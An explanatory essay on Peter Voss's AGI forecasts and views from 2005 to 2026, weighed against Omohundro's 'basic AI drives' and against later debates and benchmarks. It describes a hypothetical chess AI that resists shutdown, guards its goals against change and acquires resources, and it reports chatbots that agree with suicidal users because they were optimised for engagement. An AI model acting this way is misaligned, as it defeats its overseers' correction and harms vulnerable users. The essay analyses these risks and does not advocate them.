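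The second drive is self-preservation. Omohundro imagined a chess program whose utility is the number of games it wins. If someone turns it off, it wins no more games, so its programmer finds that "the damn thing is trying to protect itself from being shut off". As an invented example, suppose the program is expected to win 600 games if it keeps running, but there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any. Its expected number of wins is 300. If it can reduce the chance to 10% by taking a precaution that means ten fewer wins, the number rises to 0.9 × 590, or 531. The program would therefore take the precaution to win more games, even with no fear of death.

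By the same reasoning, the program would protect its utility function. If someone changed its goal from chess to draughts, it would stop winning chess games, a bad outcome under its current goal. Omohundro expected such machines to keep copies of their goals in safe places.

Most of the frightening scenarios came from the third drive, acquisition. More computers would let the chess program play more games, so it would have reason to acquire them, and eventually to build a spaceship, since most of the universe's resources are in space. Omohundro was happier about the fourth drive, creativity, which is the search for new ways to increase utility. He thought it could even lead to music, love and poetry. But he said people feared the first three would produce an AI that acted like "an obsessive paranoid sociopath".

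### Would an AGI want anything for itself?

Voss then described how much good AI would do. In Florida he had found it reassuring that an AGI would lack evolved instincts, but Omohundro's chess program resists its owner even without such instincts.

Omohundro is right about a machine only if its goal depends on what happens in the future and it understands that people could switch it off and that it could act to prevent this. Voss needs an AGI that treats each request as a limited job and an order to stop as part of that job. He expected an AGI to rewrite its own program, so it must also keep behaving this way as it does so.

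Some useful machines would fit Voss's description. A program that books flights, for example, gains almost nothing by protecting itself, since it finishes each job in a minute. But ending ageing could take decades and would use all the computers and laboratories anyone could provide, so AI scientists with that goal would have strong reasons to keep running and to acquire more resources. Their owners might avoid this by giving them one small experiment at a time, but then people would have to do the planning instead of the AIs.

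Omohundro allowed an exception that could help Voss's case. He said that a machine's drives are only tendencies, which it will not follow if its main goals give it a good enough reason not to. A designer could therefore build a chess program that values obeying its owner more than winning. But designers would then have to work to keep an agenda out, whereas Voss had said in Florida that they would have to work to put one in.

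The two men took questions together after Voss's talk. Omohundro's website linked to a recording of the discussion, but neither his page nor Bailey's report describes what they said.

### Yudkowsky, Hall and Hughes on controlling AI

Omohundro hoped that people would build their highest values, such as love, compassion and happiness, into AI. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine that the ancient Greeks had tried this. Their AIs would surely have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. Omohundro's argument makes this example more troubling, since a machine that protects its utility function would also preserve any mistakes its makers had built into it.

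J. Storrs Hall, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, made a similar point by asking how the Code of Hammurabi, a set of laws from ancient Babylon, would apply to the fraud at the energy company Enron. He did not trust fixed rules, partly because an AI that could edit its own code might remove them. He wanted developers to give AIs something like a conscience, which can apply old principles to new situations, although an AI that could remove its rules could presumably remove its conscience too. Voss expected a conscience to come with rationality, but Hall thought someone would have to instil it. Hall also proposed publishing the code of AIs so that outsiders could inspect it.

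Hughes criticized the optimists most openly. He thought AGI was probably very dangerous, both because it might magnify its owners' malice or stupidity and because it might develop intentions of its own. He had kept a gecko for ten years without ever feeling that they had communicated, although by his figure they shared 60% of their DNA, and he expected machine minds to be even stranger. He also doubted that friendliness would last, because an AI's motivations could drift or the AI could edit them. He and Omohundro disagreed on this. Omohundro's argument applies best to a machine that already has a clear utility function and can protect it, so an earlier, less orderly AI might drift as Hughes feared.

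Hughes worried that AI might even evolve by itself from programs loose on the internet. The Storm worm already attacked the computers of researchers who tried to study it. *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) reports that Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought accidentally creating an AI was about as likely as accidentally building a 747 in the back yard. The worm is only partial evidence for Hughes's worry, since people had programmed it to defend itself, but it did show that software can cause serious trouble without being intelligent.

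Voss thought the law could do nothing about AGI, but Hughes wanted governments to get involved. He proposed that people need a licence to use a dangerous AI, as they do to drive a car, and that perhaps only governments should own the most powerful ones, as with nuclear weapons. He pointed out that 40 countries had agreed in 1996 to restrict trade in supercomputers and some kinds of software. Bailey objected that governments can be dangerous owners themselves, and that nobody could permanently stop malicious people from building AIs in secret. The 1996 agreement shows that countries can agree on controls, but a supercomputer is easier to track than the knowledge that Voss thought had already spread around the world.

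Hughes also accused believers in the Singularity of a "millennialist" bias, meaning that they expected technology to bring paradise much as some religious movements expect God to. He said they would admit that AI might destroy everyone and still want to go full speed ahead. This description fits Voss's conclusions fairly well but does not refute his reasons. Hughes also acknowledged that his own belief in AGI was not entirely rational.

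### How the audience responded

Anne Corwin, an engineer who attended on the Saturday, found the speakers and audience serious, but wrote in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* that people often described the benefits of AGI in terms that were "nebulous at best". She did not name Voss. His promise to eliminate poverty fits her description, though his example of the scientists was more specific. In *Singularity summit* (2007), a blogger who had listened to the recordings listed Omohundro among the three speakers he had enjoyed so far and did not mention Voss. Another attendee, in *Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), came away with the impression that there was no consensus on when a singularity would happen, whether it would help or destroy people, or whether it would happen at all.

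## Later appearances to 2026, and how the forecasts turned out

Two of Voss's deadlines for AGI had passed by April 2014, when he spoke for an hour with Nikola Danaylov, who interviews futurists for a podcast about the Singularity. *Peter Voss on AI* (Danaylov, 2014) lists Voss's "[revised] optimism" and his timeline among the subjects they covered, but does not give the new date. They also discussed what would motivate an AGI. In a second conversation a month later, summarised in *Peter Voss [Part 2]* (Danaylov, 2014), they returned to Voss's old question of whether higher intelligence can make people moral.

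Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, blamed the delay on a lack of money and effort, and argued that purely statistical approaches were unlikely to succeed. *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), another of Voss's papers, described progress as "much slower than expected or necessary" and offered his own engine, by then called Aigo, as the better route. He mainly criticized large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. According to MPCR Lab's *Principles of AGI with Peter Voss*, he and Professor William Hahn held a public conversation in June 2025 about what AGI means, why language models may not lead to it, and how it could help people flourish.

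### The January 2026 debate

On 9 January 2026, Voss introduced an online debate between four veterans of the extropians' e-mail list: Yudkowsky, More, and the futurists Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More. The organiser, the Human+ AI Project, described Yudkowsky's position in its announcement as extreme and his metaphors as "weak foundations". Mindplex's review, *An extropian festival* (2026), also sided with the transhumanists. It covered the debate in some detail but did not mention Voss's introduction.

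Yudkowsky had changed his mind since the Terasem colloquium, when he was known for wanting to speed up the Singularity. He now argued that nobody can see how language models work inside, and that a superintelligence built by such opaque methods would kill everyone. Others replied that real AGI might be a "white box", a transparent system that reasons like a scientist, which is close to what Voss was trying to build. Voss also thought developers should stop relying on language models, but because he believed they would never become AGI, not because he shared Yudkowsky's fear that they would become dangerous.

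A white box would help with part of Yudkowsky's problem, because engineers could look up the machine's beliefs and perhaps its goals. They would still have to choose those goals well, since Omohundro's chess program resisted its owner even though its goal was perfectly transparent.

More brought up the risk of doing without AGI, which he thought could help stop people dying of old age. Voss had made the same promise in 2007. But the Mindplex reviewer also wanted people to trade and compromise with AIs, which makes little sense if AGIs have no aims of their own. The Human+ AI Project lists another upcoming discussion, with Voss and Goertzel among the speakers. One of its subjects is "bidirectional alignment", in which people and machines adapt to each other, so Voss may have to defend his view there.

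### What became of the engine

Voss gave a much fuller account of his work in a podcast interview, *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, which was online by mid-June 2026. His first AI company spent about five years developing its engine and then used it to automate call centres. Its investors did not share his interest in AGI, and he sold the company. A second company also spent five years on development before moving to commercial work. About 18 months before the interview, Voss put the commercial business on hold to concentrate on AGI.

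One customer, 1-800-Flowers, normally had to hire 3,000 extra people for two weeks around Valentine's Day. Voss said his system automated 90% of the chat support. The system was a commercial success, but it could not learn the job by reading the manuals. Voss's staff had to enter the business rules and other knowledge by hand, which cost several hundred thousand dollars. In 2002 Voss had complained that the intelligence in conventional AI belonged to its programmers, and his complaint applied to much of this system too.

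The newer version does not use the handmade knowledge. It stores what it learns in a graph, a network of linked concepts, and runs on one ordinary computer. Half of Voss's employees are what he calls "AI psychologists", with backgrounds in fields such as linguistics and education, who teach the system as they would a child of three, then four, then five. He expects it to learn largely by itself once it reaches the level of a child of eight to ten, and eventually to "hit the books" and specialise. He used the same phrase in Florida in 2005 for a stage that his company projected it would reach before the end of 2011 but still had not reached in 2026.

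Voss said his AI could reach the level of a college graduate in about 18 months, or roughly the end of 2027, if he raised more money. This condition makes the forecast hard to test, because a shortage of money could explain any delay. He explains the past the same way, saying that with enough money and effort "we could have done it 20 years ago". That may be true, but he had known since 2002 how few researchers shared his aim, so the shortage was no surprise. A forecast of when AGI will arrive has to allow for the chance that nobody funds the work.

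### His case against language models

In the interview, Voss agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that language models are an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI. He called them amazing and used them himself to look things up, but he argued that they learn in the wrong way. A child, he said, learns to talk and reason from a few million words, whereas a language model needs trillions. A child can also recognise a giraffe after seeing one picture. He said more than once that a brain runs on 20 watts, "not 20 gigawatts".

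The comparison of power is misleading because twenty gigawatts would run a billion brains, and data centres serve huge numbers of people at once. The child who recognises the giraffe has also spent years looking at other animals. The difference in the number of words is harder to explain away, and it is a good reason to look for better methods. But an inefficient method can still work, just as an aeroplane, Voss's own example in 2002, flies despite using far more energy than a bird.

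His more important objection is that a language model stops learning when its training ends. The developer sells access to the frozen model and spends another billion dollars on a replacement. Further training tends to damage the model's earlier learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Voss said he had co-written a review of more than 200 papers on attempts to make language models learn continuously, and he concluded that they never can while they depend on back-propagation. Two hundred disappointing attempts are good evidence that the problem is hard, but they don't prove it impossible. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a memory outside the network. Voss regarded such memory as a minor aid, but it made a large difference a few months later.

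### Scoring the dates

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said that, personally, "I do think we're there". If they were right, Voss's forecasts missed by the following amounts.

| When Voss made the forecast | What he predicted | Deadline | How late AGI was |
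|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | His company's projection: three to six years | December 2011 | 14 years 9 months |
| December 2005 | Less than ten years | December 2015 | 10 years 9 months |
| September 2007 | "Quite likely" in less than five years | September 2012 | 14 years |
| September 2007 | "Almost certainly" in less than ten years | September 2017 | 9 years |
| By June 2026 | About 18 months, with more funding | About December 2027 | Not yet due |

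If Huang and Brockman were wrong, the first four forecasts missed by even more. The fourth missed by the least, but it is the worst failure because Voss said AGI would "almost certainly" arrive within ten years, and it took at least 19.

Other people had little reason to trust anyone's date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead. In December 2005 that would have meant 2020 to 2030, which fits Huang's claim well. Rothblatt, Voss's host at the colloquium, predicted AI within twenty years, which was less than a year too early. The match may be luck, since anyone who gave the same answer in 1970 would have expected AI by 1995. Still, Rothblatt's estimate was closer than the one Voss based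 on his knowledge of his own project.

### Would Astra pass Voss's test?

Neither Huang nor Brockman said what he meant by AGI, so the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed. It found that no test is generally accepted, and that nobody had yet tried Astra on some of them.

Voss's own test for AGI is whether a machine can learn and carry out a new task as easily as a person. A new employee in a call centre, for example, reads the manuals, listens to some calls, and soon knows when to ask a supervisor for help. Voss said before Astra's release that language models were "nowhere near" this ability.

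The closest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a program must work out the goal of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, and 99.9% when the testers used software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. As the AGI Society notes, the benchmark's makers warn that a near-perfect score does not prove that a system is AGI. But the result is strong evidence against Voss's claim that language models cannot handle new tasks without massive preparation.

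The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% partly supports him, because it shows how much a system gains by remembering what it has just worked out. But OpenAI's model could do this without his architecture. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure improvement over years, such as an employee makes in a job, so that part of his objection remains. Astra also did less well on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a program can use a computer, completing only 72.6% of the tasks.

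Astra's other results make it hard to call language models a dead end. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, and that Astra had verified the proof. Voss had expected AGI to come first and lead to great advances in science. Some of those advances have now come without AGI, unless Astra is itself AGI, in which case a rival method reached it before his did.

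### Jobs, and who owns the assistant

In 2026 Voss promised much the same benefits as in 2007, but on a larger scale. Instead of 100,000 scientists working on ageing, he described a million copies of one cancer researcher. He now called the moral adviser "a little angel on your shoulder" that might suggest sleeping on the decision to end a relationship.

In *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, Voss predicted that AGI would eventually do most of the work people do now. He guessed that at least 80% of people would be glad to stop working or work less if they could afford it, and said that they would need some other income, perhaps from shares in AI companies. This is close to the view of Hughes, who had proposed a "social wage" at the 2007 summit, though Voss would not endorse a universal basic income as such. He also expected AGI to take a long time to spread because unions and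 professions would resist it, whereas in 2005 he had thought that it would change the world too quickly for the law to keep up.

He also had a new concern about who owns AI assistants. He accused AI companies of trying to addict their users, and said that everyone should own an assistant that runs on their own computer and serves their own interests. That would protect people from the companies, but it would also make misuse, his greatest worry in 2005, harder to prevent, because a company can't cut off a customer who is planning a crime if the assistant runs on the customer's own machine.

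### Aims that nobody chose

Voss called the fear that AI will kill everyone "nonsense". He still argued that an AGI would have no motivation of its own, but he now added that developers have to train it to value human flourishing. This is a significant change from his view in Florida, where he had expected honesty and integrity to come with rationality, and it moves him towards Hall's view that someone has to instil a machine's conscience. Such training would also give the machine an aim broad enough for Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources to apply.

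Voss had also said in 2005 that an AGI would have an agenda only if someone specifically designed one into it. His own account of chatbots is evidence against this. When his hosts asked about the role of language models in suicides and violent crimes, he answered that companies optimise these systems for engagement and agreement, so one might agree with a user who says that today is a good day to kill himself. The companies did not want this, but they rewarded the systems for agreeing with users because that usually pleases customers, and the systems also agreed when the result was terrible.

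Voss blamed this on a lack of intelligence as well as bad design, and thought that a machine that understood human values would not do it. A more intelligent machine would be better at recognising that a user was in danger, but whether it helped would depend on what it had been trained to pursue. If it had been trained to pursue engagement, it would be better at keeping people talking.

Chatbots are only indirect evidence about the AGI Voss had in mind, which would learn differently. His staff choose the few million words that Aigo learns from. If they find they have taught it something harmful, they can retrain it from scratch in a few hours at most. Those are real advantages over a model that costs a billion dollars to replace. But they would shrink once the system began to educate itself, as Voss wants it to, because nobody would be choosing what it learned from.

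His staff also run more than 20,000 lines of tests on each new version to check that it still behaves as they want. But Voss pointed out the weakness of such testing when he explained why businesses struggle with language models. Businesses can try only so many situations in advance, and they discover the rest after the system is in use.
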